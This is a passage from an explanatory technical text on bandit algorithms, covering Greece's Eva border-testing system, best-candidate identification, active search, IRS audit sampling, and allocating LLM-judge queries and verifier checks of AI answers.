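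Each type's score was an "optimistic Gittins index". Imagine a choice between a type with an unknown infection rate p and another with a known rate g, where the next test of the first type would reveal p exactly. The index is the g that makes the two equally attractive:

g = (1 − γ)E[p] + γE[max(p, g)].

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. In the earlier example, the untried type of applicant has a success rate of 90% with probability 0.4 and 10% with probability 0.6. Its expected success rate is 0.42, and its index is 0.80 if γ is 0.9 but 0.56 if γ is 0.5. The familiar type succeeds 60% of the time, so the employer should try the untried type if γ is 0.9 but not if it is 0.5. LinUCB's α is not directly tied to the weight on the future. Bastani and colleagues also preferred the index because officials could understand one risk score per type more easily than a confidence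 ellipsoid or a random draw.

### Pending tests and changing infection rates

If Eva had ignored pending tests, it would have kept testing an uncertain type until the first results came back two days later. So after assigning a test to a type with estimated infection rate p̂, it added p̂ to the type's count of positive results and 1 − p̂ to its count of negatives. This leaves the estimate unchanged and reduces the uncertainty, just like adding x times the predicted outcome to b.

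Bastani and colleagues compared allocations with and without these expected-result updates, using data for 1 September 2020. Two countries had estimated rates of 2.89 and 0.54 per 1,000. Without the updates, the algorithm would have tested about 30% of travellers from the first country and over 50% from the second. With them, it would have tested nearly everyone from the first and very few from the second.

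Infection rates also changed, so Eva discarded tests that were more than 16 days old. Each day it multiplied the counts behind its estimates by a factor, typically between 0.1 and 0.5, which made the standard deviations roughly 1.4 to 3.2 times as large. Bastani and colleagues adjusted the factor so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests in 14 days, roughly the number needed to tell a rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. Greece usually discussed stricter entry rules at about 0.5%, so these tests also served to estimate rates. LinUCB could discount past results in a similar way by multiplying A and b by a factor below 1, which leaves the predictions unchanged and increases every width.

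Each port had its own daily budget. Eva gave the next test to the type with the highest index. Among the ports where travellers of that type were still waiting, it chose the one with the most tests left. This tended to save tests for rare types at ports with few tests left. Computing the exact best allocation could have taken too long, and nobody had worked out how to combine the knapsack methods with pending tests and changing rates.

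The value of one more test at each port played a part in planning how much testing capacity it should have. If a port tests its riskiest arrivals first, one more test raises the expected number of infections found by the probability that the next-riskiest traveller is infected. This value falls as the port gets more tests.

About 40% of Eva's tests went to travellers who were not among the day's riskiest by its own estimates. The average estimated infection rate of those it tested was roughly 20% lower than if it had always chosen the riskiest. Both figures probably overstate how much Eva explored, because they ignore the limits at each port, and some low-risk travellers were tested only because they arrived where there were tests to spare. Nobody estimated how many infections Eva would have found over the season without exploring, so it is unknown whether the information it gained made up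 for testing lower-risk travellers.

### How many more infections did Eva find?

Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infections as random testing would have in August and September, but only 1.36 times as many in October, mainly because tests were less scarce. As arrivals fell, the share of travellers tested rose from about 18% to 31%, and if Greece had tested everybody, the ratio would have been 1. The lower ratio therefore doesn't mean that Eva got worse at finding infections. Assuming random testing finds infections in proportion to the share of travellers it tests, Eva found about 34% of infected arrivals in the peak season and 42% in October.

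Greece did not run random testing alongside Eva, so Bastani and colleagues estimated these ratios by reweighting Eva's own results. For example, if Eva tested 40% of the arrivals of some type and found four infections, random testing that reached 20% of those arrivals would have found an estimated two. This works because Eva chose travellers at random within each type. The researchers excluded a further 0.6% of arrivals, whom border agents picked at their own discretion, and the most extreme 2.5% of the weights. They also had to estimate how many people filed a form but never travelled.

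Eva clearly outperformed random testing in the peak season, when random testing would have found 54% as many infections as Eva (standard error 9 percentage points). Eva's lead over policies that relied on countries' published case, death or positivity figures is also fairly clear for those months. In October, those policies would have found an estimated 87% to 92% as many infections as Eva (standard errors 10 to 12 points), so that difference could be due to chance. The standard errors are deliberately conservative.

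A much smaller project in Columbus, Ohio, had too few tests to learn from. *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding* (Rayo, Faulkner and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project used Thompson sampling in 2021 to decide where to set up temporary COVID-19 test sites. The paper reports that the algorithm directed testing towards places with more new cases. But the algorithm chose the sites for only four of the 16 events, and those four were all at different library branches, so it never returned to a site where it had found cases.

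For one branch, Rayo and colleagues started with an assumed positive rate of 9.5%, which they gave the same weight as 40 tests. Two positive results in 25 tests, the average number at an event, would have lowered that estimate only to 8.9%. At average attendance, the four events the algorithm chose would have produced about 100 tests in total, compared with about 5,400 a day under Eva. Rayo and colleagues describe the project as a feasibility study and say that measuring the algorithm's effectiveness would take a large randomised trial.

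## What if the goal is not to collect reward?

LinUCB is designed to collect a high total reward, so its choices can be poor for other goals. To find the single best candidate, one should evaluate whatever helps distinguish the leading candidates, even a candidate with no chance of being the best. To find as many successes as possible in a finite pool, one should explore less as the budget runs out. To get an accurate estimate, one should evaluate where the estimate is least certain, whether or not the outcomes are good.

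### Four objectives

With T evaluations to spend, the objectives are:

- total reward: maximise E[ Σ r(t, a(t)) ], where the same arms can come back;
- the best candidate: name a candidate x̂ at the end and minimise (x\* − x̂)'θ\*, its expected shortfall from the true best, x\*;
- positives in a pool: evaluate T different candidates and maximise E[ Σ y(i) ], where y(i) is 1 if candidate i is a positive and 0 otherwise;
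- an estimate: minimise E[ (μ̂ − μ)² ], where μ is a rate or an average, or the largest error |ŝ(i) − s(i)| if every candidate needs its own score.

Total reward and the number of positives found in a pool are both sums of outcomes. But a news site can show a good article repeatedly, while an employer can count each good applicant only once, so she has no best arm to keep choosing. Her objective is therefore the number of positives found, even if she uses LinUCB to pursue it.

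In the example with three applicants, LinUCB with α = 1 chose R. But an employer who only wants to know whether P or R has the higher expected outcome should interview Q.

### Finding the best candidate

P and R differ by y = (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8). With A = diag(5, 1), the squared width of that difference is y'A⁻¹y = 0.16/5 + 0.64 = 0.672, nearly all of it from programming. Interviewing P would reduce it only to 0.667, while interviewing R would reduce it to 0.467 and interviewing Q to 0.352. Q has the lowest predicted outcome, but interviewing Q is the most informative about this difference because Q's experience is all in programming.

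Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014), in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, built algorithms on this idea. Their algorithms stop when one candidate's estimated lead over every rival exceeds a multiple of the width of the difference between them. Until then, there are two natural ways to choose evaluations:

- G-allocation makes the largest x'A⁻¹x over all candidates x as small as possible.
- XY-allocation makes the largest y'A⁻¹y over all differences y between two candidates as small as possible.

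G-allocation comes from experimental design, the branch of statistics that plans measurements in advance. A depends only on features, so an algorithm can choose every evaluation before it sees a result. A fixed plan also keeps the simple margin of error valid, while the margin that allows for adaptive choices is wider by a factor of about √d. Soare and colleagues therefore propose a compromise, XY-adaptive, which works in phases. It fixes a plan for each phase, uses the results to rule out candidates, and then plans the next phase around the differences between those that remain. It can still evaluate candidates it has ruled out.

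In Soare and colleagues' simulations, one candidate has features (1, 0) and an expected reward of 2. Its closest rival points in almost the same direction, at an angle of 0.01 radians, and has an expected reward only 0.0001 lower. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, an algorithm that evaluates only these two needs about 400 million evaluations to reduce the standard error of their difference to 0.0001. A third candidate, (0, 1), has an expected reward of 0, but about 10,000 evaluations of it give the same precision, because the first two differ almost entirely in the second feature. XY-adaptive found this direction after a few phases. The number of evaluations it needed hardly changed as the number of features increased to ten, while the fixed plans needed more and more.

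Shared features also help when the pool is large. Soare and colleagues define a measure of a problem's difficulty that is roughly proportional to the number of evaluations required. For 100 unrelated candidates, 99 of which are 0.1 worse than the best, the measure is about 10,000. If six features determine the expected rewards and the gap is still 0.1, it is at most 4d/Δ² = 4 × 6/0.1² = 2,400, regardless of the number of candidates.

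Soare and colleagues fix the confidence level and let the number of evaluations vary. *Minimax Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2021) covers the more common case of a fixed budget. Its algorithm runs in several rounds, following a G-optimal plan in each and dropping the weaker candidates between rounds. Without shared features, it reduces to Sequential Halving, which drops the worse half after each round. *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (2019) allows the items being evaluated to differ from those being chosen between. An employer choosing among applicants could, for instance, assess her current staff to learn which kinds of experience matter.

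Not knowing how complex a model the problem needs is also less harmful with this goal. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, proves that the penalty is only modest when the aim is to identify the best action, but polynomial when the aim is low regret.

### Why optimistic rules avoid informative but poor candidates

A poor candidate can be worth evaluating even when the goal is total reward. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, prove this with three arms. Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0), the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the arms are

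- the best arm, (1, 0), with an expected reward of 1;
- a close rival, (0.9999, 0.002), with an expected reward of 0.9999;
- a poor arm, (0, 1), with an expected reward of 0.

The best arm and its rival differ mainly in the second feature, so choosing the poor arm is the most efficient way to tell them apart. Over a long run of n rounds, the best strategy chooses the poor arm about 800 ln n times and loses 1 unit of reward each time.

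An optimistic rule stops choosing the poor arm much earlier. Suppose it adds √(2.5 ln n) widths to each prediction, which is enough for a valid margin of error when n is large. After 10 ln n choices of the poor arm, that arm's width is at most 1/√(10 ln n), so its bonus is at most 0.5. The prediction for the arm is also at most 0.5 too high, so its score is at most 1. The best arm's score is at least its true value of 1, so the rule no longer chooses the poor arm. It then has to learn the difference between the best arm and the rival by choosing the rival about 200 million × ln n times. Each of those choices loses 0.0001, for a total of about 20,000 ln n, which is 25 times the best strategy's loss.

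This ratio grows without limit as the rival moves closer to the best arm. The proof applies to any optimistic rule whose confidence set lies within an ellipsoid of this kind and almost always contains the true coefficients. Lattimore and Szepesvári give a shorter argument that Thompson sampling fails in the same way.

The result holds only as n goes to infinity, and in this example it is irrelevant to ordinary budgets. Over 10,000 rounds, always choosing the rival by mistake would lose a total reward of 1, while the loss from the informative choices, 800 ln n, is about 7,400. Taken at face value, the formula gives the informative choices the smaller loss only after about 150 million rounds. If the goal is to name the best arm, however, poor rewards don't matter, so there is no reason to avoid the poor arm even at the start.

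### Choosing a group in stages

Employers often want the best K applicants rather than the best one, and they use cheap evaluations before expensive ones. *Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) models this as a series of stages. Each evaluation in a given stage costs j and is as informative as s basic reviews, so its noise has a standard deviation of σ/√s. Only a set number of applicants go on to the next stage.

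Their algorithm for a fixed confidence level, CACO, concentrates on borderline cases. In each stage:

1. Evaluate every remaining applicant once.
2. Find the best group according to the current estimates.
3. Lower the estimates of everyone in that group by their margin of error, raise everyone else's by theirs, and find the best group again.
4. If the two groups are almost equally good, end the stage. Otherwise, take the applicants who are in only one of the groups, evaluate the one with the widest margin, and return to step 2.

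An applicant who will clearly be accepted or rejected gets no further evaluations, even if their exact score is uncertain. LinUCB, by contrast, would give an outstanding applicant a high score and choose them for evaluation again.

Within each stage, the bound on total cost is proportional to j/s, the cost per unit of information. Total cost rises if the shortlist after the first stage is too long, but also if it is barely longer than the final group, because the cheap reviews then have to separate nearly equal applicants. In simulations with data from a large US computer science PhD programme, the algorithms, including one for fixed budgets, made better choices than the existing process at the same cost, or comparable choices at a lower cost. The method treats applicants as separate arms and shares no information between them, so it needs several independent reviews of the same applicant.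 The programme had up to six per applicant in a stage.

### Finding as many positives as possible

*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) uses the term "active search" for finding positives in a finite pool. It assumes a model that gives each candidate's probability of being positive. With one evaluation left, the best choice is the candidate most likely to be positive, because there is no later choice that the result could improve.

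With two evaluations left, starting with the candidate most likely to be positive can be wrong. Suppose two candidates are certain to have the same outcome and are both positive with probability 0.3, while a third is independently positive with probability 0.5. Supervised ranking evaluates the third and then one of the pair, and finds 0.8 positives on average. Starting with one of the pair is better, because its result shows whether to evaluate the other or the third next. This finds 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95 positives on average.

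Garnett and colleagues prove that looking further ahead can improve the result by an arbitrarily large factor, but the computation soon becomes impossible. In one test, the task was to find papers from one conference among 38,079 research papers, using 500 evaluations. Looking four evaluations ahead would have taken about 30,500 years per choice, but discarding candidates that could not be the best choice reduced this to 12 minutes. Choosing the most probable paper each time found 167, looking two steps ahead found 180, and looking three steps ahead found 187. Random choice would have found about 29, so most of the gain over random choice came from the predictions.

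Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, found a cheap way to take the whole remaining budget into account. With m evaluations left, their algorithm, ENS, gives each candidate the score

p(x) + E[ sum of the m − 1 highest probabilities among the other candidates, once x's outcome is known ].

The score assumes that all later evaluations will happen in one batch. By the same calculation, the untried applicant type, B, was worth a trial only when at least four evaluations remained. ENS therefore needs no α, and its exploration fades as the budget runs out, whereas LinUCB's bonus does not depend on the remaining budget. ENS also accounts for how many promising candidates the pool still contains.

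Jiang and colleagues tested this on 118,678 alloys, of which 4,746 could form metallic glass. After 100 evaluations, ENS with a budget of 900 had found 89.0 of them on average, fewer than the 90.8 found by always choosing the most probable alloy. ENS with a budget of 100 had found 94.5. After 900 evaluations, ENS with a budget of 900 had found 815, compared with 798 for always choosing the most probable alloy.

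They also ran 240 drug searches, using two ways of describing each compound and 500 evaluations per search.

| Method | Active compounds found, first description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Train once on about 5,000 random compounds, then evaluate the top 500 | 189 | 134 |
| Most probable compound, updated after every result | 289 | 255 |
| ENS | 303 | 276 |

Updating after every result helped much more than looking ahead. The searches that updated also used less than a tenth as much data as the method that trained once.

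Choosing compounds in batches made the results worse. On ten of the drug searches, the best batch version of ENS found 281 compounds with batches of 50, compared with 295 when ENS chose one at a time. Simpler versions filled the batch one compound at a time and made up a result for each pending test. They found 269 compounds when they assumed that every pending test would fail, but only 221 when they drew the results at random. The assumed failures lower the predictions for similar compounds, so the batch is more varied.

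ENS relies heavily on its model, and Jiang and colleagues warn that looking ahead might do harm if the model is wrong. They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible result on every problem. Even ENS is slow for very large pools, and *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) trains a neural network to imitate it.

### Audits that must also estimate a total

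The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wants its audits to recover unpaid tax, but it also has to estimate how much tax goes unpaid in total, which it put at $441 billion in 2019. It uses a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year for the estimate and separate, targeted audits for recovery. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration with the IRS, tested whether the same audits could do both.

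They used the random-sample audits from 2006 to 2014 as if these were the whole population, since the outcomes were known for every return. In each simulated year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and the results arrived a year late. Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling (ABS), works as follows:

1. Predict the underpayment r̂ on each return with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees.
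2. Convert each prediction to 1/(1 + exp(−a(r̂ − κ))), where κ is the 600th-highest prediction.
3. Group returns with similar values into bins.
4. Choose a bin with probability proportional to its average value, then choose a return at random within it. Repeat until the budget is used up.

Increasing the value of *a* directs more audits to the returns with the highest predictions. Every return has a known chance of selection, so reweighting the results gives an unbiased estimate of the total, as it does with Thompson sampling. A few unlikely selections can change that estimate a lot, so ABS can set a minimum probability for every bin.

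| Method | Tax recovered | Audits that found almost nothing | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| UCB | $42.4m | 38.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% |
| ε-greedy | $41.3m | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| ABS, higher recovery | $41.5m | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| ABS, lower variance | $40.5m | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |
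| Random | $12.7m | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |

All the targeted methods recovered more than three times as much as random audits, and the differences between them are within the margin of error. Their estimates of the total differ far more. The first three methods base theirs on the model's predictions, and a model trained mostly on high-risk returns can be systematically wrong about the rest.

ABS removes the bias but makes the estimate much noisier. Its typical error, which combines bias and standard deviation, was about 25% to 31%, compared with 19% for always choosing the highest predictions and 10% for ε-greedy. By this measure, ε-greedy was the best method in the table, ahead of even random audits. But the IRS treats unbiased estimates as a policy priority. This makes sense because it can calculate the variance of a random sample but can't tell how biased a model is without unbiased data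 to compare it with.

The UCB method also treated noise as uncertainty that more data could reduce. Its bonus was based on how much the trees disagreed, and prediction errors were larger for people with high incomes. It selected more of them for audit than the method without a bonus did, but recovered no more tax.

### Repeating an AI judge's scores

Companies often use a language model as a judge to score other models' answers. The judge may give the same answer different scores, so people query it several times and average the results. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) studies how to divide B queries among K answers to minimize the largest error among the K averages.

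If answer i's scores have variance σᵢ² and the judge has scored it nᵢ times, the squared standard error of its average is σᵢ²/nᵢ. The rule is to query the answer for which this is largest. Each answer then gets queries in proportion to its variance, and with probability at least 1 − δ the largest error is at most of order

√( (Σσᵢ²/B) × ln(2K/δ) ).

The variances are unknown in practice, so the algorithm first queries every answer equally often and then uses an upper confidence bound on each answer's variance rather than on its reward. *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues, 2015) had used the same idea to estimate several averages equally well. *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation* (2025) extends it to outcomes with occasional extreme values.

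Saha and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,000 answers from the public dataset HelpSteer2, using two small models as judges to score four qualities, such as helpfulness. They collected 30 scores for each answer and simulated further queries by drawing from those scores. With 50,000 queries, the largest error was 16% to 36% lower than with equal allocation, and with 100,000 it was 4% to 29% lower.

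They conclude that the method needs about half as many queries. Their results support this in only four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, where 50,000 adaptive queries did better than 100,000 equally allocated ones. The algorithm also depends on a tuned first-phase length, which was about 20 queries per answer. In an example with about 11 per answer, the advantage had almost disappeared by 50,000 queries.

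The right allocation also depends on which error matters. Suppose 900 answers have scores with a standard deviation of 0.2, another 100 have a standard deviation of 1, and the budget is 10,000 queries.

| Queries in proportion to | Per quiet answer | Per noisy answer | Largest standard error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal) | 10 | 10 | 0.316 | 0.0136 |
| Variance | 2.9 | 74 | **0.117** | 0.0136 |
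| Standard deviation | 7.1 | 36 | 0.167 | **0.0078** |

Allocation by variance greatly reduces the largest error, but for any set of variances its average squared error is exactly the same as with equal allocation. Someone who wants a model's average score over all 1,000 answers should allocate by standard deviation instead.

LinUCB's width does not depend on how noisy the scores are. With a separate arm for each answer and a constant feature, the width after ten scores is 1/√11 ≈ 0.30 for both quiet and noisy answers, although their standard errors are 0.06 and 0.32. LinUCB would also favour answers with high scores, even though accuracy is no more important for those answers than for the others. Sending most queries to the noisiest candidates is right when every average matters equally, but it would be a mistake for an employer who wants successful interviews.

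Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, extend the problem to several judges with different prices. They prove that each answer needs only one judge, the one with the lowest product of cost and variance. Like Saha and colleagues, they assume that a judge's scores are right on average. On HelpSteer2, the method's errors levelled off above zero as the budget grew, possibly because the judges' average scores differed from the consensus they were meant to estimate. More queries can't correct such a bias, but audits by people can. A judge that always gives the same wrong score has zero variance, so the method would choose it over an equally expensive judge that is noisy but right on average.

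## How have bandit methods been used to allocate checks of AI outputs?

AI systems can propose answers faster than people can check them, and automatic checks also take time and computing power. Several research groups use bandit methods to decide which AI answers to check, and how. In their experiments, much of the gain came from moving on as soon as an answer looked good enough. Predicting from features which answers would pass added little, and no experiment found a clear gain from an exploration bonus.

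### Bandit terms in verification

| Bandit term | When checking AI outputs |
|---|---|
| Candidate | A proposed answer, or a question that could get another answer |
| Context | What is known before the check, such as the answer's length, the model's stated confidence or its agreement with other answers |
| Evaluation | One call to a verifier |
| Cost | Tokens, seconds or a person's time |
| Reward | The verifier's verdict or score |

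Total reward is usually the wrong objective here, because one correct answer per question is enough. Suppose a model has written ten answers to an easy question, each correct with probability 0.9, and ten to a hard question, each correct with probability 0.2. Once one answer to the easy question has passed, checking another still has an expected reward of 0.9 but is no longer useful. Checking an answer to the hard question has a 20% chance of finding that question's first correct answer. LinUCB with a small exploration bonus would keep checking answers to the easy question.

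### Predicting which answer will pass

*Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Fact Checking with Large Language Models* (Prakash, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, describes the system closest to LinUCB. The task is to decide whether retrieved evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is conflicting. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, writes up to 15 justifications per claim, each ending in a label. Each pull sends one justification to a verifier, a fine-tuned version of the same model, which scores it between 0 and 1. The system then uses the label from the highest-scoring justification.

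A linear model predicts these scores from seven features. They include the justification's similarity to the evidence, its length, its use of the numbers in the claim and the share of justifications with the same label. The procedure is:

1. Generate three justifications and check the one with the highest predicted score.
2. Update the linear model with the verifier's score.
3. Check the most promising of the remaining justifications, update again and generate a new one.
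4. Repeat step 3 until one label's best score is at least 0.15 above every other label's, with at least three checks done. Also stop if five checked justifications all have the same label, or after 15 attempts at generating one.

The rule has no exploration bonus, so it amounts to LinUCB with α = 0. It also starts a new linear model for every claim. The average claim got about eight checks, which is hardly enough to estimate seven coefficients and an intercept. A model shared across claims would have had more than 20,000 results to learn from by the end of the main test.

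That test used 2,495 claims involving numbers, from a dataset called QuanTemp.

| Method | Justifications generated | Verifier calls | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 15 | 37,425 | 37,098 | 19.7 hours |
| Stop early, check in order | 22,915 | 22,719 | 11.4 hours |
| Stop early, linear model chooses | 24,255 | 20,582 | 12.4 hours |

Early stopping accounted for 87% of the reduction in verifier calls. It lowered macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives the three labels equal weight, from 51.5 to 49.4. The linear model avoided another 2,137 calls but increased the total runtime, because it needs a pool of justifications to choose from.

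Even the saving of those 2,137 calls may not come from the model's predictions. According to the pseudocode, the procedure ends after its fifteenth attempt with two justifications still unchecked, so no claim can get more than 13 checks. Without the linear model, 1,110 claims used all 15 attempts, and two fewer checks on each would have saved 2,220 calls.

Prakash also tested the ordering alone, keeping the pool of justifications and the number of checks fixed. With six checks out of 15, the linear model scored a macro-F1 of 49.9, compared with 48.7 for checking in order. With ten out of 50, on 500 other claims, it scored 50.7, compared with 49.8 for the first ten justifications and 45.4 for a random ten. But the first ten and a random ten should do about equally well, unless the order of the sampling temperatures mattered. On a second dataset, of 200 political claims, the random ten did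 better than the first ten by about 2.2 points. The linear model's gain of about one point is smaller than these differences, so it is weak evidence that the predictions help.

The verifier's quality mattered far more. A single unchecked justification gave a macro-F1 of 39.9. Checking all 15 raised this to 51.5 with the fine-tuned verifier, but only to 41.5 with DeepSeek-R1 7B, a small general-purpose model that Prakash prompted for a score.

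The stopping rule also needs a cap on the number of checks. Each label's best score can only rise as more justifications come in, so two labels can both end up near the maximum. Without a cap, one claim went through 1,827 checks, and the scores of the top two labels still differed by only 0.0003.

### Moving on when an answer passes

Zuo and Zhu (2026), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, use stopping to shift effort between questions. Each pull generates and scores one more answer to a question. In each round, the algorithm pulls every open question once, and it closes a question when one of its answers reaches a set score. The questions share one budget, so closing the easy ones early leaves more for the hard ones. The basic algorithm uses no features and no exploration bonus.

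Suppose that 90 questions have a 50% chance of a correct answer on each attempt, 10 have a 5% chance, and the verifier is always right. If attempts on each question stop at the first correct answer, solving all 100 takes 90 × 2 + 10 × 20 = 380 attempts on average. Giving every question four attempts, or 400 in total, would solve only about 86. Equal allocation needs 59 attempts per question, or 5,900 in total, to give each hard question a 95% chance of being solved. Zuo and Zhu prove more generally that their algorithm needs a budget of order Σ 1/pᵢ, ignoring logarithms, where pᵢ is the chance of a correct answer on each attempt at question i. Equal allocation for n questions needs n times the largest 1/pᵢ.

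The experiments compared the algorithm with equal allocation and with a two-stage method that first estimates each question's difficulty and then divides the rest of the budget. The models were Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-4B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. All are small or inexpensive, and newer models outperform them.

The largest gains came with a perfect verifier. On 479 programming questions from LiveCodeBench, with an average of eight answers per question, the DeepSeek model solved 91.0% under the adaptive rule and 81.1% under equal allocation. The gain remained when both methods used the same number of tokens. However, the task was to predict a program's output, and the verifier could find that output by running the program, so anyone with such a verifier wouldn't need the language model's answer.

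With a learned scorer, the gains were smaller. For Llama 3.2 1B on 500 mathematics problems, with an average of 16 answers per problem, the gains over equal allocation were:

- 10.7 percentage points in the share of problems with at least one correct answer, if an answer key closes the problems;
- 3.9 points in the same share, if the learned scorer closes them;
- 2.5 points in the share for which the system also picks a correct answer as its final one.

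The learned scorer was a 7B model that rates each step of a solution. The budget averaged 32 answers per problem. With the answer key, easy problems received an average of 6.5 answers and hard ones 85, compared with 23 and 51 with the learned scorer. Under the learned scorer, many easy problems evidently kept receiving attempts after a correct answer, which used up attempts that the hard problems needed.

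The accuracy gain was up to 3.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with Gemini 3.0 Flash as the judge and one to four answers per problem. For Qwen3-4B on a mathematics competition, where a problem closed once more than half of its answers agreed, the gain was 3.3 points, or one of the competition's 30 problems.

Zuo and Zhu also tried a UCB rule on the hardest problems. It gives the next attempt to the unsolved problem with the highest value of average score + λ/√n, where n is the number of answers so far. As λ rose from 1 to 3, the share of problems solved fell from 16.1% to 12.5%, or from nine to seven of the 56 problems. This difference may be due to chance. If the scores came from the answer key, every unsolved problem has an average score of 0, so λ can't affect the order. They did not test λ = 0.

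Optimism about the average score also works poorly for this goal, because it favours problems the model is likely to solve anyway. With a rule that favoured problems with more varied answers, the model solved up to 21.4% of problems. The model gave more incomplete or badly formatted answers to the problems it never solved, which may be why variety was a useful signal.

### Choosing the answer and the check together

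Checks can differ greatly in cost. In *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm choose both an answer and a verifier. Each pull calls one verifier on one answer, at a known cost. Repeated calls can give different verdicts, and an answer is good if its average score is above a threshold for every verifier. The aim is to certify as many answers as possible within the budget while limiting the chance of any false certification to δ.

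If verifier m costs cₘ per call and the answer's average score is Δₘ above the threshold, certification costs about

ln(1/δ) × Σ 2cₘ/Δₘ²,

where the sum runs over the verifiers. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer that a verifier accepts 60% of the time costs 16 times as much to certify as one that it accepts 90% of the time. A limited budget should therefore go first to the answers that are cheapest to certify.

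The algorithm, BMA-GAI, doesn't know the averages, so it puts a confidence interval around each one and works as follows:

1. If some pair of answer and verifier has had very few calls, sample it.
2. Otherwise, use the intervals to calculate an optimistic and a pessimistic certification cost for each answer.
3. Pick an answer whose optimistic cost is no higher than the lowest pessimistic cost of any answer.
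4. Call the verifier that is furthest behind the number of calls it is likely to need for that answer.
5. Certify the answer once its lower confidence limits reach the thresholds for all verifiers.

This form of optimism differs from LinUCB's because uncertainty makes an answer look easier to certify. The answers share no features, so checking one gives the algorithm no information about the others.

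Xue and colleagues tested BMA-GAI on 100 school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset, each with one answer from Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. They used three verifiers, each using more of the budget per check than the last. The first checks whether the response contains a readable final answer, the second has Qwen3-8B solve the question again and compares the results, and the third does this five times and takes the majority answer. BMA-GAI certified more answers than equal allocation, which certified almost none on small budgets. It also did better than an adaptive method that had the same confidence intervals but ignored how much of the budget each check uses. Adapting the allocation and accounting for budget use therefore both helped, but the test included no adaptive method without optimism for comparison.

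In simulations, taking costs into account helped most when bad answers passed the cheap checks and failed only the most expensive one. When bad answers failed the cheapest check, both adaptive methods wasted similar amounts on expensive checks of them.

The certificates require a great many verifier calls. With 100 answers, three verifiers and δ = 0.05, a verifier must accept an answer 163 times in a row before the lower limit reaches 0.5. For the medium and expensive verifiers together, that means solving the question 978 more times. The rule also requires 163 calls to the cheap verifier, even though its verdict on a fixed answer can never change. The counts are this high partly because the intervals allow for more noise than yes-or-no verdicts can have. A tighter bound would reduce the 163 calls to about 35.

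Even then, the certificate would show only that Qwen3-8B consistently reaches the same answer. If the model misreads a question the same way every time, its wrong answer will still receive a certificate.

### A cheap judge with a few trusted audits

Saha and colleagues collect repeated scores from a judge, but repetition doesn't remove the judge's bias. One remedy is to have a language model judge every output and have people audit a few of them.

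*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses a bandit method to choose the best of several system configurations. Each configuration is an arm, and pulling it runs the configuration and returns a judge's score. The algorithm can then request a human verdict. The paper proves that without human verdicts, no number of judge scores can guarantee finding the best configuration. For example, suppose the judge rates A at 0.80 and B at 0.75, but overrates A by 0.10 and B by 0.02. B is actually better, at 0.73 to A's 0.70, but collecting more judge scores would increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

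The natural place for audits is where the judge seems unreliable, but this distorts the estimate of its bias. Suppose the judge overrates 100 doubtful outputs by 0.30 and 900 others by 0.02, so its average bias is 0.048. If people audit half of the doubtful outputs and 5% of the rest, the average error in the audited sample is 0.167. Dividing each error by that output's chance of an audit, as with the tax audits, corrects this:

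(50 × 0.30/0.5 + 45 × 0.02/0.05) / 1,000 = 0.048.

As before, this works only if every output has a known chance of an audit, so LinUCB can't choose the audits on its own.

The algorithm uses the judge for most evaluations, audits mainly where the result could change which configuration it chooses, and stops when one configuration is clearly ahead. Any reduction in audits comes from the judge's information and this targeting. The algorithm adds no bonus to a configuration's predicted reward, because the goal is to identify the best one rather than to collect reward along the way. One case study in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* uses MT-Bench, a public set of conversations in which both people and a language model compared two responses. The arms are language models, and the best by human verdict is GPT-4, a 2023 model.

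The number of human audits a judge saves depends on how often it agrees with people. Suppose people accept half of all outputs, the judge's errors go equally in both directions, and there are enough judge verdicts that their sampling error is negligible. A human verdict then has a variance of 0.25. With 90% agreement, the difference between the judge's verdict and the human's has a variance of 0.10, so correcting for the judge's bias takes 40% as many audits as using human verdicts alone, for the same precision. With 70% agreement, the variance is 0.30, and this simple correction is less precise than using human verdicts alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly finds that its own correction is more precise than human evaluation alone only for some combinations of the judge's accuracy and the true success rate.

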